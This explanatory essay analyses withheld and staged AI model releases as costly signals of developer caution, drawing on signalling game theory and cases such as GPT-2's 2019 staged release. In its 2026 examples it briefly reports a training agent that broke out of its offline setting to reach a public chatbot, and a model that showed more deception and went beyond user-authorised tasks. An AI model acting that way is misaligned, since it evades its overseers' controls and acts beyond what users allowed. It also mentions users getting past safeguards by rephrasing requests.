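# Withheld and staged AI model releases as signals of developer caution

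## What is a withheld or staged release, and why would anyone read it as a signal?

Companies that build large AI models usually offer them to customers soon after finishing them, since an unreleased model brings in no sales. Occasionally a company withholds a model or limits its release and cites safety as the reason. In a *withheld release*, the developer chooses not to offer a finished or nearly finished model to the public. In a *staged release*, it releases the model in steps, by model size, user group or capability, with time between steps to observe the effects. Under *restricted access*, selected organisations get the model while the public waits.

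Withholding or staging a release changes what people can do with a model, and it may also change what they believe about the developer. Outsiders cannot see how seriously a developer's managers take risk, so they have to infer it from what the developer does. Game theorists call a hidden trait like this a *type*. Here, the type is whether a developer is cautious or indifferent to risk. A *costly signal* is an act that informs others about the sender's type because a sender without the trait would lose too much by copying it. Giving up months of revenue may be such a signal. *Decoding Intentions*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), already applies this idea to AI policy. One of its three case studies covers the signals that companies send when they develop and release language models.

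### Where a developer can stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives the model broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning (rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others). They alternate this refinement with tests until the results meet their specification. They then add components such as a chat interface and content filters, deploy the system, and continue to monitor and update it.

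A developer's engineers may use a withheld model every day, perhaps to build its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, because the labour of AI researchers is the scarcest and most valuable that an AI company can automate, and they think some systems may never be released externally. They add that competition could push companies to cut back external release and keep their best systems to themselves, which would give even a careless company a reason to withhold a model.

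A developer can pause at any of these points, and in the autumn of 2026 companies paused at several. On 30 November Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait between training a new model and using it for research on future ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had paused during training. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs, which was supposed to work offline, found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October,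 according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). In the same month it shelved the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. News coverage conflated the two decisions, but a pause in training delays every later stage, while shelving a release need not slow a company's research.

Companies can also plan such halts in advance. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes pledges that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay deployment, or development itself, until certain protections are in place.

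### The forms that restraint takes

In silent withholding, the developer holds a model back and tells nobody. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and did not release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said on a podcast that the company had feared starting an arms race, and he called the choice "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Outsiders can learn from a silent decision only if it leaks or the developer discloses it later.

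In announced withholding, the developer says that the model exists but the public will not get it. GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent case. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October launch after the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised.

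Staging by size goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and considered too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI published smaller versions first and, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, released the model in stages over the rest of that year. Developers can also stage by access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that first runs the model on its own servers for a small group of trusted partners, widens the group, and then publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run. The order matters because a developer can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats staged access as one of six levels between fully closed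 and fully open.

A restricted release stops short of general availability. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but offered the model only to chosen technology partners. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the aim was to give defenders a head start before less responsible actors had similar tools.

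A developer may instead release the model and block some of what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Users can still sometimes get around such safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request or splitting it into smaller steps.

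The last form is postponement, where the developer still means to launch but later. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is an example, since the company paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up. Postponement is probably the hardest form to interpret from outside, because software launches often slip for reasons unrelated to caution.

### Who watches, and what they want to know

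*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers express to one another, users, regulators and the public that their work will benefit society. These audiences want different information.

Rivals want to know whether a competitor will keep taking precautions that slow it down. Customers want to know whether the product is safe, but they can rarely check for themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares them to airline passengers, who cannot check the software that helps fly the plane. Customers who cannot tell a safe system from a risky one will not pay more for the safe one, so the developer loses part of its commercial reason to invest in safety.

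Governments need to judge whether companies will restrain themselves or whether the law must do it, but regulators see little of what happens before launch. Most legal duties begin when a company releases a system externally, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), so the decision to release or withhold is one of the few events that officials can observe. Foreign governments watch too, and may draw conclusions about a whole country from the conduct of one company. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research which found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

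A catastrophe would destroy the value of investors' shares, but a long enough run of missed launches might too. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its stock market debut, when investors had good reason to ask how much revenue its managers would give up.

Staff know far more than any of these groups, but some are still unsure what their managers would do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to unwire.hk's summary, the companies were debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use or release them only for particular purposes, and some employees worried that management would put commercial interests first. For these employees, a withheld release is evidence about their own employer and may affect whether they stay.

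### Why a developer's own word counts for little

If a company simply tells all these people that it is careful, they have reason to discount the statement, because a careless company could publish the same one just as easily. Game theorists call such a statement *cheap talk*. Listeners discount it most when the speaker gains from being believed and nobody can check the claim, and both conditions hold for AI developers.

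*Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, explains why it is hard to check a developer's claims that its AI is benign. A general-purpose system has both harmless and harmful uses, so no single demonstration can cover them all. Disclosing the information that would settle the matter may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of how outsiders struggle to verify claims even about narrower technologies. A true statement may also become false later, because a company's plans can change.

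*Finding ways to credibly signal*, a reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It argues that once simpler reassurances stop working, a developer will not know how to get good evidence of its own project's safety, let alone prove it to others. Askell and her co-authors made a related point in 2019, that a company may be overconfident and release a harmful system in good faith. Outsiders can therefore doubt both whether a developer is sincere and whether it is right. Holding back a product can at most ease the doubt about sincerity, because a company may give up a great deal of money for safety and still misjudge what its model can do.

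Some people no longer trust what developers say about safety. After Anthropic amended one of its core safety principles, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Someone who takes that view will see the announcement of a withheld model as more marketing. Such an announcement is easy to make, so any evidence of caution would have to come from the withholding itself and the *cost of delay*, meaning the revenue, market position, investment and talent that the developer loses by not releasing the model.

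### Why a rival's belief matters

Rivals are an especially important audience because their beliefs affect how much care every developer takes. Brundage argues that developers will cut corners to keep up with others who may already be doing so, unless they have credible signals that those others are being careful. Such signals would give them room to slow down, since "it's easier to play it safe when you know others are doing so".

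Askell, Brundage and Hadfield give the reasoning a mathematical form. Suppose that speed brings a large reward and that care takes time. A company that trims its safety work moves up the expected ranking, its competitors move down, and they now have a reason to trim as well. Call a company's payoff *a* if it and its rival both take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that the rival will take care. Taking care is then the better choice when

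*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

A made-up example shows how much the company's choice can depend on *p*, the chance it gives to its rival being careful. Let *a* be 4, *b* 0, *c* 3 and *d* 1. Taking care is then worth 4*p* and cutting corners is worth 1 + 2*p*, so the company should take care whenever *p* is above one half. If it puts *p* at 40 per cent, it cuts corners, and if its opinion of the rival improves enough to raise *p* to 60 per cent, it takes care, even though nothing else has changed. A withheld release could improve rivals' opinion of the developer in this way if they read it as a sign of caution.

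Trust will not always be enough. If *c* rises to 5, so that a company gains more by exploiting a careful rival than by matching it, cutting corners is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the company believes about its rival. Trust alone then does nothing, and someone has to change the payoffs, for instance through liability or regulation. In some games trust even makes matters worse, because a company that expects its rival to go slowly sees a chance to pull ahead. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge this exception. They also say that being first may bring less advantage in AI than people assume, which would weaken the race, and that companies that meet repeatedly can build trust more easily than a single round suggests. So Brundage's argument depends on developers that would rather be careful if they could count on their rivals to do the same, which seems plausible for at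 least some of them.

### A useful delay and an informative one

People who argue about held-back models often confuse whether the delay made the world safer with whether it revealed anything about the developer.

A delay can be useful without revealing how cautious a developer is. If a law required every company to wait three months for outside tests, the tests might prevent real harm, but nobody could tell cautious companies from indifferent ones because they would all wait. Game theorists call this *pooling*, and they call it *separating* when different types of company act differently. A company can also do good by silently withholding a model, but outsiders learn nothing from it at the time.

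Withholding a model can also be good evidence of what a company cares about without making the public safer. A company might give up a season's sales, only for a competitor to launch an equally dangerous model the next week. Continued internal deployment can also leave some of the danger in place. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee safety.

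Judging whether Anthropic's six-week training delay was useful takes different evidence from judging what it revealed about the company's caution. Its usefulness depends on what Anthropic did with the time. The company said it would move technical staff to safety, security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and build computing systems that better protect its model weights against theft. To judge what the delay revealed, an observer needs to know what Anthropic gave up by waiting and whether a company indifferent to risk, in the same position, would have given up as much. Amodei's reference to "costly delays" doesn't settle this, because a chief executive indifferent to risk could have written the same thing.

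## When does holding a model back separate a cautious developer from one that only wants to look cautious?

Economists first worked out when a sacrifice is good evidence of a hidden trait by studying job applicants, who all want employers to think they are capable.

### Why expense alone proves nothing

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes an employer who cannot tell, when hiring, how productive an applicant will be. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y*, counting effort as well as money, and the more productive workers *y*/2.

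Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of schooling, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who meets the requirement nets 2 − *y\**, which is less than 1 if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker who meets it nets 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. So if the requirement is between 1 and 2, the more productive workers go to school, the others don't, and the employer guesses correctly about each of them.

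The employer can sort the workers only because schooling costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, either everyone or no one would find it worthwhile, and employers would learn nothing from it. Raising the schooling requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the more productive workers more but doesn't help the employer sort any better.

Spence also found stable outcomes in which people pay for schooling and employers learn nothing from it. In one example, half the workers are productive, and the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone with the schooling and 1 to anyone without it. If the requirement is below half a unit, every worker meets it, because they would lose more in wages by skipping school than they would save.

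Delaying a release loses a developer about the same sales whether or not its managers care about risk, so the lost sales alone can't show caution, just as schooling that is equally hard for everyone can't show ability. A delay may even be better evidence of wealth than of caution, because a company with large reserves can bear it more easily. Spence made a similar point about schooling, which can be informative for one kind of job and not for another, depending on which ability makes it easier. A delay is evidence of caution only if a cautious developer gets something from it that an indifferent one does not. The obvious candidate is the prevention of harm, which a cautious developer weighs against the lost sales and an indifferent developer ignores.

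### A small game

A simple game makes the condition exact. A developer has finished an AI model and either releases it or withholds it. Observers know the situation but not the developer's type, and they start with a belief of 30 per cent that it is cautious. Four quantities determine what the developer does:

- *L* is the cost of delay.
- *B* is what the developer gains if observers become certain that it is cautious. A weaker belief brings a proportionate share, so a belief of 30 per cent is worth 0.3 × *B*.
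- *P* is the publicity that the developer gains by withholding, whether or not anyone believes it is cautious.
- *H* is the expected harm that withholding avoids, as the developer itself values it. For an indifferent developer *H* is zero.

Suppose observers treat withholding as proof of caution and release as proof of indifference. A developer that releases then gains nothing. An indifferent developer that withholds gains *B* + *P* − *L*, and a cautious one gains *B* + *P* + *H* − *L*. The two types act differently, and so confirm what observers believe, when

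*B* + *P* < *L* ≤ *B* + *P* + *H*

The delay has to cost more than an indifferent developer could recover in trust and publicity, but no more than a cautious developer is willing to bear. These two limits differ by exactly *H*. If the AI model is plainly harmless, *H* is zero for everyone and the two limits are equal, so a company cannot show caution by withholding the model, however much money it loses.

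The table gives five cases with invented numbers. In each, *B* is 50, *H* is 60 for a cautious developer, and the starting belief is 30 per cent.

| *L* | *P* | Cautious developer | Indifferent developer | Belief in caution after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | withholds | releases | 100% |
| 100 | 60 | withholds | withholds about 11% of the time | 80% |
| 100 | 120 | withholds | withholds | 30% |
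| 10 | 0 | withholds | withholds | 30% |
| 150 | 0 | releases | releases | does not arise |

If a delay costs 100 and brings no publicity, the cautious developer gains 10 by withholding (50 + 60 − 100), while the indifferent one would lose 50. Only the cautious developer withholds, so observers can be sure that a developer that does so is cautious.

If publicity is worth 120, the indifferent developer profits from withholding even if nobody thinks it is cautious. Both types therefore withhold, and observers still put the chance that a developer is cautious at 30 per cent. The same happens without publicity if the delay costs only 10, because being thought 30 per cent likely to be cautious is worth 15.

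When the loss from delay is 150, even the cautious developer releases. Withholding would leave it 40 worse off (50 + 60 − 150), although everyone would believe it was cautious. Observers who see a release then have no reason to think worse of the company, since even one that cares about harm may lose too much by waiting.

The case with *P* = 60 takes more working out. If every indifferent developer released, observers would trust anyone who withheld, and an indifferent developer could then withhold and gain 10 (50 + 60 − 100). If they all withheld, belief would stay at 30 per cent and each would lose 25 (15 + 60 − 100). So only some of them withhold, and their number settles at the point where an indifferent developer does equally well either way. Writing *b* for observers' belief after withholding, this happens when

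50*b* + 60 − 100 = 0

which gives *b* = 0.8, a belief of 80 per cent.

To find how many imitators produce that belief, suppose 300 of 1,000 developers are cautious. All 300 withhold, since each gains 60 by doing so (40 + 60 + 60 − 100). For them to make up 80 per cent of the developers that withhold, the total must be 375, so 75 of the 700 indifferent developers, or about 11 per cent, also withhold.

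An 80 per cent belief that a developer is cautious isn't proof, but it could still change what a rival does. In the example from Askell and her co-authors' formula, a company took care once it thought the chance that its rival would too was above one half. If cautious developers take care and indifferent ones do not, a rise in that belief from 30 to 80 per cent is enough for the company to take care.

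The result also depends on what observers expect. Take the case where a delay costs 100 and brings no publicity, but everyone expects developers to release and thinks no worse of those that do. A release then preserves the 30 per cent belief, worth 15. The cautious developer would gain only 10 by withholding, even if it convinced everybody, so it releases as well. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether observers think worse of a developer for releasing.

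Spence found several stable outcomes in the job market too, some of which depend on employers' beliefs that are never tested. An employer who is wrong about people with a certain level of schooling will not find out if nobody gets that much schooling. Spence's employer sees how productive each worker is some time after hiring, but people who watch AI developers may wait years for comparable evidence, so their mistakes could last longer.

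### What the sceptics' objections amount to

Sceptics say that companies withhold models for publicity, or because the models are weak, unfinished or too expensive to run. The first objection is about what a company gains by withholding a model, and the others are about how little it gives up.

The publicity objection is a claim about *P*. A company that announces a model too dangerous to release may attract press coverage, investors and customers for its other products, and it keeps these benefits even if many people doubt its motives. Spence similarly wrote in a footnote that any other return to schooling, such as status, should be added to the wage. If the total return is too high relative to the cost of schooling, everyone invests heavily in it and employers may learn nothing from it.

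The other objections are that *L*, what a company loses by withholding a model, is small. A company loses little if customers would not have wanted the model. If it lacks the chips to serve the model, a launch would have brought in few sales or taken computing power from products that already sell. If the model is unfinished, the company has no sales to lose yet. Internal deployment also reduces *L*, because a developer that uses the withheld model to build the next one recovers part of what it gives up.

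Only the difference *L* − *P* affects the developer's choice, so a smaller loss from delay weakens the evidence in the same way as a larger gain from publicity. With the numbers above, only cautious developers withhold when this difference is between 50 and 110. Between 15 and 50, some indifferent developers also withhold, and the probability that a developer who withholds is cautious equals (*L* − *P*)/*B*. Below 15, all developers withhold.

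A sceptic therefore has to say how much the publicity was worth, or how small the loss was. If the loss from a delay is 100, publicity worth 30 changes nothing, because an indifferent developer would still release. If the loss was really only 40 because computing power was scarce, observers should lower their belief to 80 per cent. But if both claims are true, *L* − *P* is 10 and the delay is no evidence at all. The game can't establish whether the claims are true of a particular release, so that requires separate evidence.

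Outsiders have to estimate *L* as the company sees it, which may differ from what an accountant would calculate. CSET warns that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments and from companies in other sectors and countries. Losing a quarter's revenue may matter a great deal to a company short of cash, but very little to one that cares mainly about the race to build its next system.

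How a developer discloses its decision also matters. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that developers choose how and through which channels to reveal an AI capability, as well as whether to reveal it. In the game, a company that wants observers to believe it should keep *P* small, for instance by telling regulators and rivals privately instead of holding a press event.

A developer that secretly withholds a model and expects nobody to find out gets neither *B* nor *P*, so an indifferent developer would do it only if it lost nothing by the delay. A cautious developer would do it as long as *L* did not exceed *H*. A secret decision that later leaks could therefore be stronger evidence of caution than an announced one. The argument fails if the developer expected the story to come out, or if the only account of it comes from the developer.

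Developers may also be unable to choose a delay of the right length. Spence showed that a difference in cost is not enough if schooling comes only in fixed amounts, because less productive workers may also choose a small amount, and a large amount may not be worthwhile even for productive workers. If a developer can choose only between a short delay that costs 10 and a long one that costs 150, it cannot show its caution, although a delay that cost 100 would have done so.

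A delay that distinguishes cautious developers from those that only want to look cautious may stop doing so later. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, by Rosenstock, uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads whether or not anyone plans it. If developers that withhold models keep winning praise and customers, indifferent developers are likely to copy them, and observers will then have to discount the practice. Rosenstock considers how easily a company could send a signal without the conduct that is supposed to go with it. Withholding a model is harder to fake than an ethics statement because the public can tell whether the model is available, but a company can still withhold one without being cautious. Rosenstock also sees a danger in signals that put companies at too great a disadvantage, because those companies may not survive against competitors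 that don't send them.

### Four ways to pay

Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so the employer can judge them only by the cost of their schooling. But AI developers are few and release one model after another, so a promise they break this year may hurt them next year.

Political scientists have studied this kind of cost in relations between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can *sink costs* by doing something that is expensive from the start, such as mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by creating audience costs, which are penalties that people at home will impose if the leaders do not follow through.

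*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) extends this to four kinds of costly signal, classified by when the sender pays the cost and whether payment depends on what the sender does afterwards. CSET applied them to AI.

*Tying hands* exposes the sender to a penalty only if it breaks its word. A developer ties its hands when it publicly promises not to release a model until outside testers have finished with it. This fits Spence's condition well, since a company that means to keep the promise does not expect to be penalized. But the penalty has to be larger than what an indifferent developer would gain by breaking the promise. Suppose that gain is 100. If the penalty is 40, the indifferent developer will make the promise, benefit from the trust and then break it. If the penalty is 150, it will make the promise and keep it. Observers can't identify the indifferent developer by its promise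 in either case, but with the larger penalty they don't need to, because both types will wait. Patell and Guest derive the corresponding result for states, showing that a large enough penalty can hold back both aggressive and restrained states without revealing which is which.

It is unclear how much an AI company suffers for breaking a safety promise. Critics such as Khlaaf publicly attacked Anthropic when it amended a core safety principle, but criticism does little harm if customers and investors stay. Breaking a precise promise is probably more damaging than breaking a vague one, because the breach is easier to see.

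A *sunk cost* is one that the sender has already paid and cannot recover. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI systems. For a withheld release, the sunk cost includes the money spent on tests and the sales already lost. When OpenAI dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, it permanently lost that month's sales of the model. Sunk costs are useful evidence because observers can look back at them, but they don't restrain the developer in future.

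*Installment costs* fall due later and do not depend on how events turn out. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. When a developer announces a delay, most of the lost sales are still to come, so the cost is mainly an installment cost. Restricted access works the same way. Each month that Claude Mythos Preview is open only to chosen partners costs Anthropic another month of general sales, unless the company could not have served more customers anyway.

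The weakness of installments is that the sender can stop making them. A company that announces an open-ended delay in the autumn could launch before Christmas and lose very little. Quek notes that such installments may need tied hands to support them. In practice, a developer would have to say publicly what must happen before it releases the model, so that people would notice if it launched early.

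*Reducible costs* also come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them by doing what it said it would. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is prepared to fight. The shelters are expensive, but they reduce its losses if war comes. CSET's examples for AI include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings are easier to understand. A developer planning staged releases could build a system for checking users' identities and monitoring how they use new models. The system would make each later staged release cheaper, but the developer would waste much of the money if it went back to launching models all at once.

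Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about two unnamed countries in a dispute over territory, one of which threatened war. Quek set the cost of sending the threat at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and asked how likely the country was to carry it out. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low, but sunk, installment and tied-hands costs did so only when they were high.

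If people judge AI companies in the same way, a short and moderately expensive delay may persuade almost nobody, while a modest investment in staged release might persuade some. The evidence for this is thin because the participants were judging a threat rather than an act of restraint, and they were members of the public rather than rival developers or regulators. However, Quek cites another study in which an elite group responded to costly signals much as a national sample did.

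Most real acts combine several kinds of cost. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argued that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, since the troops cost money whether or not war follows and make victory more likely if it does. Slantchev's model included both effects and allowed bluffing, which models with only one of them had not. The comparison with AI is loose, but a withheld AI model, like mobilised troops, remains useful to its owner, so withholding it may be a smaller sacrifice than it looks.

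### When stakes grow and people change

The game assumes that both types of developer gain the same amount, *B*, from observers' trust. Patell and Guest explain why this assumption may fail when future stakes are very large. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The adversaries might otherwise start a war to stop the United States from acquiring such AI.

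An aggressive state and a restrained one both want to avoid that war. Suppose each would lose *c* in the war, and the aggressive state would gain *V* by dominating its adversaries later. The restrained state will sacrifice up to *c* to reassure its adversaries. The aggressive state will sacrifice up to *c* + *V*, because reassurance spares it the war and also gives it the chance to dominate. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one, so sunk costs cannot separate them. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Costs that depend on later conduct work better in principle, but they would have to be about as large as *V*, which may be enormous. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. They add that if powerful AI brings rapid economic growth, sums that look huge today may look trivial to a state that has it.

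The problem carries over to companies if an indifferent developer has more to gain from trust than a cautious one. If the indifferent developer's gain is *B′*, a delay can separate the two only if *B′* is less than *B* + *H*, which is 110 with the earlier numbers. An indifferent company might value a reputation for caution at 500 if it expects that reputation to keep regulators away until it has a system powerful enough to dominate the industry. No delay could then distinguish it from a cautious company, which would release its model long before the cost of waiting reached 500.

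This seems unlikely for most launches. The stakes are perhaps a few months' revenue, and a company that abused its reputation would still face courts, customers and chip suppliers. States face fewer such constraints, and adversaries may be unable to punish a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful. The problem is more serious when people take a withheld release as evidence of how a company would handle far more capable future systems. Giving up some sales in 2026 reveals little about what the company's managers would do if they could control a whole industry.

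Patell and Guest are less pessimistic when adversaries are unsure what the United States intends or whether AI will bring it such power. An adversary with real doubts needs only enough reassurance to keep it from starting a war. The same probably holds for a rival company that is undecided about cutting corners.

Patell and Guest's other difficulty, the *type shift problem*, is probably at least as serious for companies. Signalling theorists usually assume that a sender's type is fixed, but a government can get new leaders, or its leaders can change their minds. Patell and Guest show that even a small chance of such a change can undo a signal. Suppose an adversary is certain that the United States is restrained today but thinks it might turn aggressive before its AI is ready. The adversary will stay at peace only if the probability of that change, multiplied by what the adversary would then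 lose, is no greater than what it would lose in a war. If an aggressive United States would be ten times as bad for the adversary as a war, a probability just above 10 per cent is enough to make it attack.

How cautious a company is can change when a chief executive leaves, investors gain influence or money runs short. Anthropic gained new shareholders when it listed on the stock market, and they may not share its founders' view of risk. Suppose observers are 80 per cent sure that a developer is cautious, and that a cautious developer has a 20 per cent chance each year of becoming indifferent. If observers get no new evidence and indifferent developers never become cautious, their confidence should fall to 64 per cent after one year and about 51 per cent after two.

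Patell and Guest suggest that states can counter such doubts by continuing diplomacy, which gives adversaries new evidence of their intentions, and by appointing people with a record of restraint. A developer could likewise withhold or stage later releases when the risks justify it, and make its promises hard for new managers to abandon.

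## What did OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 show?

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early and unusually well-documented case of a developer holding back a language model over safety concerns. OpenAI publicly explained each stage of the release, outside researchers tested the model between stages, and two students published a copy of the largest version before OpenAI did.

### Four releases in nine months

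GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs and often stayed coherent, but it also repeated itself and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on subjects that came up often in its training data, such as Brexit.

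OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, about 8 per cent of the full size, and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It said it could imagine these uses, but did not claim to have seen any. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It thought that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss how to publish such work.

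In February, OpenAI gave no timetable for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. It now said the pauses between releases would also give people time to discuss what such models meant for society. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the May version. It also shared the two larger models with selected partners and published about 250,000 text samples for each model and setting so that others could work on detecting machine-written text.

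OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, together with a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models and a report on the first six months. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but said a partner's findings or misuse of the August version could change that plan. It published the full model in November. Other developers had released larger language models by then, so waiting longer would have provided very little protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that future developers would have a complete example of a staged release.

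### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious. However, a person had generated the articles and periodically selected some for readers to see, in imitation of a real disinformation campaign. The study is therefore a fair test of the danger from an organised campaign with a human editor, but weaker evidence about fully automated abuse, where nobody has time to choose the best samples.

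Before the November release, Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. Anyone who wanted to deceive readers could already download the 774-million model, so the extra harm from publishing the full model depended on that 0.19-point gain. Because the gain was so small, OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model.

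This reasoning makes sense, but its result depends on what the developer has already published. The full model scored 0.84 points higher for credibility than the May version, and OpenAI might have hesitated over a jump of that size. A developer that releases models in small enough steps could find every increase negligible without ever considering whether the total is acceptable. The scores also measured only how convincing the text was. OpenAI had worried about the scale of abuse too, and a survey of readers can't measure how much cheaper a model makes it to flood a website with posts.

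Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller set of texts, to represent white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each position. Extremists could evidently do the same, but the researchers did not establish that any had tried.

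OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised about 95 per cent of the text generated by the full model. Suppose that a large website has a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. It concluded that websites would have to combine detectors with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

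OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or cases of misuse. For most of that time the public had only the smaller versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The Middlebury and detection results gave OpenAI reasons to wait, while the other two favored publishing. In May it had listed the factors it would weigh, including demand for good uses and the chance that others would copy the model. But it never said what result would stop a release, so outsiders could not check whether it had based its decision on the evidence.

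### What the critics objected to

Machine-learning researchers often criticized the February decision, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to CSET. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the widely used programming library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt and irresponsible fearmongering. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained that OpenAI had shown the large model to journalists but, as far as he knew, to no outside researchers.

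Other critics thought the model was unremarkable. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, mocked the announcement in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) as a "puffy press release" with an animation of dancing text. He summarised the work as training a language model on a lot of data and showing that it was useful. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could also spread fake news.

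Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued that secrecy hurt students and academics with the fewest resources. She also argued that it did little to stop malicious groups, who could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had published.

These complaints don't fit together perfectly, since researchers lose little when a company withholds an unremarkable model. They are easier to reconcile if the model's design was unremarkable and only its size made it impressive. Researchers with plenty of computing power could then build their own, but the people Anandkumar was worried about could not.

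Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, was more sympathetic. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he agreed that the model contained no great technical advance, but argued that showing what a technology can do is often the most important step. He compared the decision to security researchers' practice of warning the people affected by a software flaw, and giving them time to prepare, before publishing the details.

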